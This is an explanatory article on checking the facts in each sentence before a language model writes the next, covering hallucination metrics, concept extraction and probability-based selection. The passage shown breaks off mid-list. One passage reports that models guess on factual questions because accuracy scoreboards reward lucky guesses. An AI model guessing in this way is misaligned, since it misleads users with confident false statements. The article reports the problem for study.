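# Checking the facts in each sentence before a language model writes the next

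## False facts in long answers, and where a check can be placed

Sentence-by-sentence checking is a method for reducing false statements in text that a large language model writes. A program stops the model after each sentence, lists the facts in it (such as a date, an occupation or a place), tests them, usually against web pages, and repairs the sentence if any fail. The model then writes the next sentence. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, July 2023) set out the method and tested it mainly on GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, November 2023) described a similar loop that also separates facts the evidence contradicts from facts it merely fails to support.

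### How a false fact gets into a sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For a prompt x, the probability of a text made of tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product of single steps:

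P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This procedure never checks the sentence against the facts. Suppose the model is writing about Rick Mahler, a baseball pitcher born in 1953, and has reached the words "was born in". Either "1953" or "1954" would make a fluent sentence. If the training text rarely mentioned Mahler's birth, the model may spread its probability over several years, and the software will pick one of them anyway. The tone is the same whichever year comes out. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default, so sounding plausible is almost no evidence that a statement is right.

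According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, models guess rather than decline to answer partly because most scoreboards rank them by accuracy, which gives credit for a lucky guess but none for a blank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, a right one 22% and a wrong one 26%. The older o4-mini declined only 1% of the time, and was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. It therefore scores higher on accuracy, despite making nearly three times as many errors. In a long article, the model has the same choice at every date and place, and declining is even easier there because nobody asked for that particular fact and the model can leave it out.

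### What the word "hallucination" covers

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Definitions vary, however. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions. Kim and colleagues would restrict the term to errors stated with confidence, which would exclude a wrong answer such as "I am not sure, but perhaps 1954". They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Error rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

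The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations matters more for checking. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the evidence, while the evidence neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If a reference page gives Mahler's birthplace as Austin, Texas, then "born in Jupiter, Florida" is intrinsic. If the page has nothing about his childhood hobbies, a remark that he collected stamps as a boy is extrinsic, though it might be true.

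Both terms presuppose some body of evidence, and people often confuse two standards here, truth about the world and faithfulness to a supplied document. Researchers working on tasks such as summarization were originally concerned with faithfulness. If a newspaper clipping misprints Mahler's birth year as 1935 instead of 1953, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and correcting the year would make it true but unfaithful. A program that checks a sentence against web pages can only measure agreement with those pages. How well that agreement indicates truth depends on whether the search finds the right pages and whether the pages are correct.

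### Scoring a long answer

Long-form generation means writing answers of several sentences or more, such as biographies, explanations and reports. These answers mix true and false statements, so grading a whole answer as right or wrong is of little use. The usual remedy is to split the text into atomic claims, which are short rewritten statements of one fact each, and grade each claim separately. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) is the best-known metric of this kind.

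*It's All Training* (2026) gives a worked example of the procedure. The prompt is "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?" A second model, acting as judge, breaks the answer into claims: that Scipio was a Roman general, that he was a Roman statesman, that he lived from 236 to 183 BCE, and so on, typically 5 to 25 of them. The judge then compares each claim with the Wikipedia article and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is

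FActScore = supported claims / all claims

An answer with 20 claims, of which 17 have support, 1 meets a contradiction and 2 remain inconclusive, would score 85%.

This measures precision and ignores omissions, so an answer consisting only of "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general" would score 100%. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) warn in *HalluHard* that a model can inflate its precision by making fewer and less informative claims. To address this, they grade a fixed number of randomly chosen claims from each answer. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but it does not penalize a model for making only safe claims.

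The formula also treats an inconclusive claim as if it were false, which can matter a lot. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the articles moved from the starting subjects to more obscure ones, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed under 2%. Nearly all the rest were unverifiable because Wikipedia didn't cover them. *LLMPEDIA* interprets this to mean that the model was not asserting more falsehoods on obscure subjects. The audit can't establish that, since an unverifiable claim may be false. There is also some reason to suspect guessing, because Fan and colleagues found in a separate test that models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but to answer wrongly about real, little-known ones.

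Later metrics change how the claims are chosen. As *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains, FActScore's extraction method works for biographies but not for other subjects. A successor, SAFE, replaces vague references such as "he" with names and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, though critics found that it also drops many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims.

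### How often leading models err now

The lowest published figures for false facts in long answers come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its accompanying charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These figures cover the FActScore prompts and LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers about concepts or objects such as people and places. Fan and colleagues report some of the highest figures, on HalluHard, a benchmark of questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions.

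| Test | Model | Error rate without search | Error rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | gpt-5-thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore prompts | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These figures largely measure different things. LongFact covers only subjects that are documented extensively on the web. HalluHard tests niche knowledge and requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim fails if the cited source does not exist or does not contain what the model attributed to it. A true statement attributed to the wrong paper therefore counts as a hallucination, so the 60% for Opus 4.5 is not the share of its statements that are false. For programming, the rate is the share of whole answers with at least one invented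 package or function. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of verdicts about content, compared with 92.5% between two humans.

In HalluHard, search cut the rate at which Opus 4.5 cited wrong or nonexistent sources on research questions from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only to 29.5%, and for GPT-5.2-thinking it stayed at 51.6%. One cause was that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. On legal cases, search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking (33.5% without search, 35.6% with it). In a separate test of literature reviews, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*.

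Ordinary use probably lies between these extremes. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, against 12.7% for the earlier o3. The newer model made nearly as many correct claims per response (7.2 against 7.7), so its lower error rate did not come from saying much less. If errors fell independently across about seven and a half claims per response, roughly three in ten of gpt-5-thinking's responses would contain a wrong claim of some kind. Only 4.8% contained at least one major error, so either most of the errors were minor or they clustered in the same responses.

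OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and OpenAI cautions that error rates in such conversations are much higher than in normal use. The result is good evidence that models are still improving, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often Astra makes factual errors in normal use.

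### Before, between or after

A developer who wants fewer false facts in a long answer can put a check in any of three places.

The most common place for a check is before the writing starts. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This gives the model facts that its training data lacked or that have changed since. Kang and colleagues object that the model can still get details wrong in a long text if nothing checks them afterwards, and the HalluHard results with search support this. The search also can only be based on the question, because nobody knows yet which facts the model will state.

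When the check comes after the whole answer is written, a program can look up exactly the claims that the model made. But later sentences may already rest on an early mistake. If the opening of a biography puts the birth in the wrong state, the next paragraph may describe a childhood there, and correcting the first sentence won't fix that paragraph. Kang and colleagues argue that such accumulated errors require increasingly complex revisions.

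Checking between sentences is meant to combine the benefits of acting before and after the text is written. The program knows what the model has just claimed, and the rest of the text does not exist yet. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques for finding and repairing errors would also work on a finished text. They work during the writing so that the model continues from the corrected sentence, which should make the later sentences more accurate and coherent. The size of this benefit depends on how often one false sentence leads to another. The checks require extra calls to the model and to a search engine, and the writing stops while they run. Varshney and colleagues accept this because reliability matters more at present and computing keeps improving. A developer can also act at more than one point, as in one version of EVER, which retrieves passages before writing and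 also checks each sentence.

Varshney and colleagues outline the loop with an example in which the prompt asks for an article about Rick Mahler. The program stops the model after its first sentence, which describes him as "a Major League Baseball pitcher who was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida".

1. The model, on instruction, lists the concepts in the sentence, meaning the words that carry checkable facts: "pitcher", "Major League Baseball", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
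2. The program looks at the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each concept when it wrote them. Low values mark the concepts most in need of a check.
3. The model turns a doubtful concept into a yes-or-no question. Here there are two: "Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?" and "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
4. A web search supplies text that bears on each question, and the model answers from that text. The year passes. The birthplace fails.
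5. The model receives the faulty sentence together with the search results and an instruction to remove or replace whatever is wrong. It keeps the occupation and the year and changes the birthplace to Austin, Texas.
6. The program adds the repaired sentence to the prompt, and the model writes its second sentence as the continuation of an article about a man born in Austin.

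## What a checkable concept is, and how it is pulled out of a sentence

Varshney and colleagues consider it infeasible to check a whole sentence at once, because one sentence can contain several facts that need separate lookups. To test a sentence such as the one about Rick Mahler, their program first picks out its concepts, which are spans of one or more words that each carry a checkable fact.

The program tests what the sentence says about a span, here that Mahler was born in 1953, because a year alone can't be true or false. When Varshney and colleagues label concepts by hand, they likewise mark one as hallucinated if the information about it in the sentence is wrong. The extracted list contains only the words, however, so the model has to work out each concept's role later, when it writes a question about it. Many of the hard cases for this method arise because the list leaves out that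 role.

Fact-checking systems use other units too. An example from Varshney and colleagues shows the differences. In a biography of a golf administrator, GPT-3.5 wrote: "After college, he worked as a lawyer for the PGA Tour ..."

| Unit | What it is | Example from this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A span of the original words that carries a checkable fact | "lawyer" |
| Entity | A named or numerical item | "PGA Tour" |
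| Atomic claim | A short rewritten statement of one fact | "He worked as a lawyer." |
| Linked pair | Two items that the sentence explicitly connects | "Deputy Commissioner" and "1989" |
| Whole sentence | All the facts together, with a single verdict | The full sentence |

Many concepts are entities, but some, such as "lawyer", are not. An atomic claim has its own subject and verb and can stand alone, but a model has to write it and may make a mistake. Checking the whole sentence leaves nothing out, but a single verdict does not show which part failed.

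A single verdict on a whole sentence can also miss a wrong detail. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check summaries and answers against a source text. The model first judged each sentence as a whole. If the sentence passed, the model then judged each entity in it separately, using the full sentence as context. On all three datasets and with both models, the two checks together had a higher F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms) than either check alone. With GPT-4 on short answers, F1 was 0.771 for entities alone, 0.832 for whole sentences alone and 0.844 for both. Across all the tests, adding the entity check to the sentence check raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.04. Lei and colleagues attribute the gain to the model overlooking details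 when it judges a sentence by its general meaning. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for checking names, numbers and noun phrases separately, because a sentence with one wrong name still closely resembles the evidence.

### Three extraction methods

Varshney and colleagues tried three ways of extracting concepts from a sentence. One was an entity extractor, an off-the-shelf program that tags names, places and dates. It returned "the PGA Tour", "Tour" and "1989" from the golf sentence but missed "lawyer" and "Deputy Commissioner", so a false occupation or job title would have gone unchecked.

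They also tried a keyword extractor, a model trained to pick out key phrases. It found "lawyer" and "Deputy Commissioner", but it also returned "worked" and "eventually", which aren't useful to look up. It split "PGA Tour" into two words and left out 1989, probably the easiest fact in the sentence to check.

They preferred to ask the language model that was writing the article to pick out the concepts. The prompt was "Identify all the important keyphrases from the above sentence", and it asked for a comma-separated list. The model returned "college", "lawyer", "PGA Tour", "Deputy Commissioner" and "1989", which is about what a human checker would pick. This method also needs no separate tool.

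The evidence for this preference is thin. Varshney and colleagues show the output of the three methods on four sentences and give no error rates. They write in one place that the instructed model found all the important concepts and in another that it found the majority. The difference matters because a missed concept never becomes a question, so no later step in their loop is designed to catch it. An unnecessary concept usually only adds a search.

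### The test set

To test the whole procedure, Varshney and colleagues chose 150 topics, 19% from sports, 13% from music and the rest from politics, film, history and other fields. They wanted to avoid obscure or ambiguous subjects, so they took the names of people from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and the other topics from the longest Wikipedia articles. Choosing topics this way probably also made evidence easier to find.

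For each topic, they gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) the prompt "Write an article about" followed by the topic. They checked the first five sentences of each article themselves, 750 in all, using web searches. They did not hire crowd workers because some sentences required several searches and careful reading. In a few cases they found nothing that supported or contradicted a sentence, and counted these as extrinsic hallucinations. They labelled the individual concepts as well as the sentences.

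The average sentence had 18.6 words and 3.27 concepts, and the average concept was 1.79 words long. Concepts therefore made up just under a third of the text, and checking every concept in five sentences would take about 16 questions. The number of concepts per sentence varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.63.

This third of the text is more informative than the rest. Varshney and colleagues tried to detect false sentences from the lowest probability the model had given to any token. Using only the tokens inside concepts worked somewhat better than using all of them. The area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.623 rather than 0.568. Function words such as "who" can have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

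### The extraction prompt in EVER

Kang and colleagues also have the model extract the concepts, but they give it more specific instructions. The model must list all objective facts, leave out the main subject and any subjective terms, and include every numerical detail. The prompt includes four worked examples before the new sentence.

One example is a sentence about Claude Monet. The answer lists the dates 14 November 1840 and 26 December 1926, the address "Rue Laffitte, Paris, France", the words "French" and "painter", the names of Monet's companions and the phrase "founder of Impressionism", but leaves out "Claude Monet". This makes sense, because the biography is about Monet and a question about the name alone would test nothing. Varshney and colleagues have no rule that excludes the subject, and in one of their examples the subject, the physician John Russell Reynolds, is listed as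 a concept.

The Monet sentence contains a mistake that checking each concept separately can't catch. It names Monet's companions as Auguste Renoir, Edgar Degas and Pierre-Auguste Renoir, but the first and last are the same man. Both names are on the list of concepts, and both would pass a check because Renoir was a companion of Monet.

The other examples follow the instructions loosely. A sentence about the actor Lee Min-ho mentions awards for outstanding performances in popular films, and the answer drops "outstanding" but keeps "popular films". Another sentence calls Pablo Escobar the leader of the Medellín Cartel, and the answer lists the cartel but not the word "leader". If the model then asked only whether Escobar belonged to the cartel, it would not test the claim that he led it.

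### Hard cases

The entities in a false sentence are often real. GPT-3.5 wrote that the actor Marshall Manesh was best known for roles in *How I Met Your Mother* and *The Middle*. Both shows exist, but Manesh appeared only in the first. Concept checking can handle this kind of error because the question connects the concept to the main subject, as in "Was Marshall Manesh in *The Middle*?"

An error is harder to catch when it lies in how two concepts are connected. Suppose a woman studied law in Leeds and medicine in York, and the model swaps the cities. If each subject and each city is checked separately, every answer is yes, even though the sentence is false. A question that tests both concepts together can catch the error. In Varshney and colleagues' example, the model generated such a question for the concept "University of London" in the biography of Reynolds, asking whether Reynolds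 studied medicine there. However, the extraction step does not guarantee that the question will combine the concepts in this way.

Negation can cause the opposite mistake. "Monet was not born in Normandy" is true, because he was born in Paris. The concept is "Normandy", and the obvious question is whether Monet was born there. The answer is no, and a program that treats every no as an error would change a correct sentence. The extraction prompts of Varshney and Kang and their colleagues do not mention negation, so either the question has to keep the "not" or the program has to allow for it.

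Sometimes the error is in the sentence's main subject. When asked for an article about Harry S. Kennedy, GPT-3.5 described him as the 35th President of the United States, in office from 1961 to 1963, which is true of John F. Kennedy. A question such as "Was Harry S. Kennedy the 35th President?" should still expose the error, even if the name is not on the list of concepts. But the program would then mark the presidency as the failed concept, which doesn't show whether the name or the office should change. In this case the model changed the name, which made the sentence true but irrelevant to the article.

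A concept is hard to check when its sentence uses a pronoun in place of the subject's name. In "He was born in Sydney in 1971", searching for "Sydney" and "1971" is useless without the person's name. Varshney and colleagues put the topic of the article into the prompt for the question, and Kang and colleagues also forbid pronouns in the question. Adding the topic works when "he" is the person the article is about, but it may fail when "he" is that person's father. Jia and colleagues link each pronoun to the most recently mentioned entity, which fails if the previous sentence ended with someone else's name.

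People disagree about whether vague praise can be checked. Varshney and colleagues marked as correct a sentence saying that critics had praised the novelist Eleanor Arnason's exploration of gender, race and identity. Kang and colleagues exclude subjective terms, but some get through. Of 300 concepts they examined on which their system had found too little information for a verdict, 9% were matters of opinion, such as whether the footballer Bobo Baldé had left a lasting impact on the sport. Human annotators also have trouble deciding what is checkable. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three people decide which sentences in answers from Microsoft Copilot contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round, and 0.72 in the final round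 after they had discussed their disagreements.

### How splitting distorts a sentence

A developer could avoid some of these problems by having the model rewrite each sentence as atomic claims, which state the relation as well as the entity. But the rewriting introduces its own errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A bad split may keep only the claim that he was a mathematician, so the false claim that he was a food critic goes unchecked. It may add claims that the sentence never made, such as that Babbage was a dancer. Or it may leave "French mathematician" in one piece, so that a single verdict has to cover both a true fact and a false one.

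These differences affect published scores. Wanner and colleagues used six methods to split the same biographies, written by 12 language models, into claims, and the FActScore changed with the method. The average number of claims per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest average, in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

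Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that smaller claims are always better, because splitting has no clear stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim about each state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They are more concerned about lost context. Their example is a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but leaves out the topic. A search may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker will then reject a claim taken from a true sentence.

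A fact-check can reach the correct verdict using the wrong evidence. For example, from a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, a model might extract "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building architect named John Miller would support. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose testing an extracted claim by fact-checking it twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible, and seeing whether the verdicts agree.

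Their own extraction method, Claimify, removes unverifiable content and then looks for ambiguity before it splits a sentence into claims. For example, if a sentence states that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B", it is unclear whether each company did both. Claimify keeps such a sentence only if the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation. Otherwise it extracts no claims from the sentence, even if some parts are clear. That is reasonable for a tool that grades finished text, but in a sentence-by-sentence loop the ambiguous sentence would go into the article unchecked. The program would do better to have the model rewrite it.

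Concepts avoid only part of this criticism. Because a concept is a span of the original sentence, a program can confirm with a text search that the model did not invent it. But an extractor can miss concepts, and the model can still lose context when it writes the question. For example, "Is Miller an architect?" leaves out the same context as the claim "Miller is an architect."

### Linked pairs and the full sentence

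*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) responds to these problems by keeping the whole sentence and extracting only pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects. Its entities include ordinary noun phrases. The system grades finished responses, but since it judges one sentence at a time, a similar check could run before a model writes its next sentence.

The pairs form a graph in which each entity is a point and each pair is a line between two points. The lines have no labels, so the model reads the exact relation, including any "not" or "about", from the sentence itself. The program uses the graph only to decide how closely to check the sentence. It measures the graph's diameter, which is the number of lines on the shortest path between the two points that are farthest apart. For the woman who studied law in Leeds and medicine in York, that path runs from Leeds through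 law, the woman and medicine to York, so the diameter is 4.

The procedure has six steps:

1. The model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable. In the others it replaces pronouns with names and removes subjective parts, but otherwise changes as little as possible.
2. It lists the linked pairs in each sentence, and the program builds the graph.
3. The program searches the web for the sentence and keeps the top ten snippets.
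4. If the graph is in one piece and has a diameter of 3 or less, the model judges the sentence as a whole. The verdict is supported, refuted or not enough information.
5. Otherwise the model judges each pair, with the full sentence in view. One refuted pair refutes the sentence, and the sentence passes if the evidence supports every pair.
6. If no pair is refuted but some remain undecided, the model turns each group of undecided pairs into a new claim and the program searches again. One refuted claim refutes the sentence, and the sentence passes if all the new claims do. In any other case the verdict is not enough information.

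To test this, Wang and colleagues needed verdicts on sentences, but an existing benchmark, FastFact-Bench, had human verdicts on separate claims. They used GPT-5.1 to match each claim to the sentence it came from. Two human annotators checked a sample of the matches and agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them. The resulting dataset, FastFact-Sent, has 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses. The evidence supports 4,098 of the sentences, refutes 309 and is insufficient for 613.

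Since 82% of the sentences are supported, a checker that approved everything would be right 82% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each type of sentence, which would be 50% for such a checker when the choice is between supported and not supported. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they compared several ways of representing a sentence:

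| What the model checks | Balanced accuracy | Refuted sentences recognized | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence only | 64.7% | 14.6% | 695 |
| Linked pairs without the graph | 64.4% | 1.7% | 1,158 |
| Triples of subject, relation and object | 67.9% | 28.6% | 2,001 |
| Semantic roles (who did what, when and where) | 71.8% | 28.9% | 1,446 |
| ElementCheck | 71.3% | 25.3% | 1,123 |

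Pairs alone did no better than the whole sentence. ElementCheck did about as well as semantic roles and used fewer tokens. Most of its advantage seems to come from the second search. When Wang and colleagues turned off the graph-based selection, adding the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%. When they turned the selection back on, accuracy was about the same, at 71.3%, but the share of sentences that needed a second search fell from 58.6% to 21.4%.

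There is less evidence that the graph picks the right sentences for close inspection. In a separate test without the second search, Wang and colleagues compared different rules for choosing which 37% of sentences got the detailed check. Choosing by graph gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, while choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random gave between 65.1% and 65.7%. A gain of a percentage point or less over random choice is weak support for the idea that a sentence's structure shows how hard it is to check.

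ElementCheck had a higher average score than earlier fact-checking systems with all five language models tested. The score multiplies balanced accuracy by the share of sentences covered. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck only narrowly beat SAFE (52.4% against 51.6%), but with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, it scored 65.9% and the next best system, VeriScore, scored 54.1%. Its lead comes partly from covering more sentences. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third system all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74% at separating supported from unsupported sentences. When the task also required separating refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

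ElementCheck also did not clearly beat systems that split sentences but restore the context. It scored 68.8% on the two-way choice, against 68.7% for DnDScore and 69.6% for VeriFact, and DnDScore scored higher on the three-way choice. So the criticism of splitting applies mainly to splitting without context.

Spurious pairs reduced accuracy much more than missing ones. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the extracted pairs at random, balanced accuracy stayed at 71%, presumably because the model could still read the full sentence. When they added spurious pairs at a rate of 10%, it fell to 61%. Real extraction produces spurious pairs at about that rate, since two other models judged that 10.5% and 12.5% of the pairs in a sample of 400 had no explicit connection in the sentence. But a missing item is the greater danger in a loop that tests only the concepts on its list.

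A stronger judge helped ElementCheck catch more errors but also raised more false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ElementCheck flagged 56% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of the supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it flagged 80% of the unsupported sentences and 33% of the supported ones. In a sentence-by-sentence loop, each false alarm would send a supported sentence to be rewritten.

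## Which concepts in a sentence are most likely to be wrong

Checking one concept can take several model calls and a web search, and an average sentence contains about three concepts. A developer can check them all or try to predict which are false and check only those.

Kang and colleagues' method, EVER, selects concepts by type, such as dates, numbers, jobs and locations, and the model writes a question about every one, regardless of how confident it was in its words. Varshney and colleagues' program scores each concept using the model's token probabilities and checks only the low-scoring ones, starting with the lowest. As soon as one fails, it stops checking and repairs the sentence. With a good ranking, a false sentence may need only one search, but a second false concept further down the list never gets its own question.

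### Three ways to score a concept

A concept often consists of several tokens, so the program has to combine their probabilities. Varshney and colleagues tried three formulas. Suppose a model writes a three-token name and gives its tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.98 and 0.97:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.75 |
| Normalized product | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.66 |
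| Minimum | the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ | 0.30 |

The root in the second formula keeps long names from scoring low just because they have more tokens.

Varshney and colleagues prefer the minimum. In their example, a model that is unsure who the US president is gives "Joe" a low probability, then gives "Biden" a very high one because the two words often occur together. The second probability shows only that the model can complete the name. Averaging the two would hide the model's doubt about "Joe". The minimum was also the best of the three at detecting errors on the concepts they had labelled by hand.

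### How much the probabilities reveal

On average, the model gave false concepts a probability about 0.15 lower than true ones. On Varshney and colleagues' graph, the share of concepts that were false fell as the probability rose, but only from roughly 70% at the lowest probabilities to roughly 30% at the highest, where the probability was close to 1.

The signal is also weak for whole sentences. The area under the precision-recall curve, given earlier, was 0.568 for all tokens and 0.623 for concept tokens. Guessing would score about 0.475, because 47.5% of the sentences were false. The score for all tokens is therefore less than a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score of 1, and the score for concept tokens is a little over a quarter of the way.

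Varshney and colleagues call the score just a signal. When they measured how well their checks detect errors, they turned the selection off and checked every concept, so those results don't measure how many errors a threshold would have skipped.

### DRAD: searching only at doubtful entities

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use similar scores to decide when a model should search. Their system, DRAD, finds the named entities in the text with an off-the-shelf tagger. It then calculates two numbers for each entity. One combines the probabilities of the entity's tokens. The other combines their entropies, where the entropy of a token measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary W:

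H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every w in W

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens, which the chosen token's probability alone doesn't show. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.4. If one other token has the remaining 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If 600 other tokens share the 0.6 equally, the entropy is 4.5. The higher entropy reflects greater uncertainty about the next token, even though the chosen token is equally probable in both cases. Su and colleagues contrast "Bill Clinton was born and raised in", where a model can confidently add "Arkansas", with "Alice's childhood neighbor now lives in", which any place name could complete.

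DRAD flags an entity if its probability is below one threshold or its entropy is above another. It then cuts the text off at that point, searches using the surrounding words, and has the model continue with the search results in the prompt.

Su and colleagues tested the detector on biographies written by GPT-3. The formula hardly mattered. Averaging an entity's token probabilities scored 89.3 out of 100, taking the minimum scored 88.8, and using only the first token scored 87.6. These results don't support the preference for the minimum, although the differences are small. Leaving out the words between the entities made more difference. An average over all tokens scored only 83.2, presumably because easy words such as "to" and "in" dilute it, while the minimum over all tokens scored 87.5.

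These scores are hard to compare with the 0.623 of Varshney and colleagues, though they look much better. Su and colleagues took their comparison figures from SelfCheckGPT (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset. Most of the sentences in that dataset were false, and guessing alone scored about 73.

The savings in searches were large. With GPT-3.5 answering questions step by step, Su and colleagues compared several rules for when to search:

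| When the system searches | Two-step questions: exact answers | Two-step questions: searches each | Yes-or-no questions: correct | Yes-or-no questions: searches each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 22% | 0 | 64% | 0 |
| Once, before writing | 26% | 1 | 65% | 1 |
| After every sentence | 38% | 9.61 | 62% | 5.48 |
| At any low-probability token | 24% | 5.29 | 60% | 2.25 |
| At a doubtful entity (DRAD) | 39% | 1.40 | 76% | 0.53 |

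DRAD matched or beat searching after every sentence, using at most a seventh as many searches. On the yes-or-no questions, searching after every sentence did slightly worse than never searching, which fits Su and colleagues' warning that unnecessary searches can bring in irrelevant text. But the systems also worded their searches differently, so timing may not explain all of DRAD's gain. The answers were much shorter than an article. DRAD checks only named entities, so it misses wrong occupations, the limitation described earlier.

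### When probability and truth come apart

Su and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge, where the model tends to be uncertain, from errors caused by false information in the training data, where it may be confident in a wrong answer. If many web pages repeated the wrong birthplace for Rick Mahler, the model would give that town a high probability, and a program that chooses what to check by risk would skip it. EVER would still check the birthplace, and would catch the error if the search found a reliable page.

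There is some evidence that checking every concept also works for obscure subjects. Kang and colleagues grouped the people in their test by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. EVER's factual precision stayed about the same from the least-viewed group to the most-viewed, while RRAR, a system that corrects finished text, did not reduce errors for the less-viewed people. The two systems differ in so many ways that this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of concepts contributed.

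A true concept can also have a low probability. In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a low token probability shows only a lack of confidence and that systems should not treat it as a sign of error. They train classifiers to decide when to search. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also uses trained classifiers, called probes, to score each token.

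A concept often gets a low probability only because there are several correct ways to continue the sentence. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography saying that the actress Taral Hicks appeared "in films such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. Any of the three could come first, so even a model that has learned all of them may give each a fairly low probability. Synonyms such as "lawyer" and "attorney" can split the probability in the same way. Taking the minimum token probability makes these false alarms more likely, since one low value is enough. Rare names can also score low when they are correct, because the training data contains few examples of them and more common names take some of the probability.

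As with extraction, an unnecessary check does much less harm than a missed error, which is a reason to set the threshold high enough that many correct concepts are checked too.

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities. For these models, Varshney and colleagues suggest checking every concept, or using a rule of thumb to choose as many as the budget allows. One obvious option is to choose concepts by type.

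### What HalluEntity found

Yeh and colleagues tested how well such scores find individual false words and phrases. They took 157 biographies written by ChatGPT for which the FActScore dataset already had verdicts on atomic claims. GPT-4o matched the verdicts to the original words, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. This gave them 18,785 labelled entities, 15% of them false. Their entities include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even function words.

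Seventeen open-weight models then read the biographies, and Yeh and colleagues calculated five scores from the probabilities that each model gave to ChatGPT's words:

- Likelihood is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so an improbable token gets a high score.
- Entropy is the same measure that DRAD uses.
- CCP tries to deal with the problem of wording. It looks at the ten likeliest alternatives to each token and counts only those that agree with the chosen token or contradict it.
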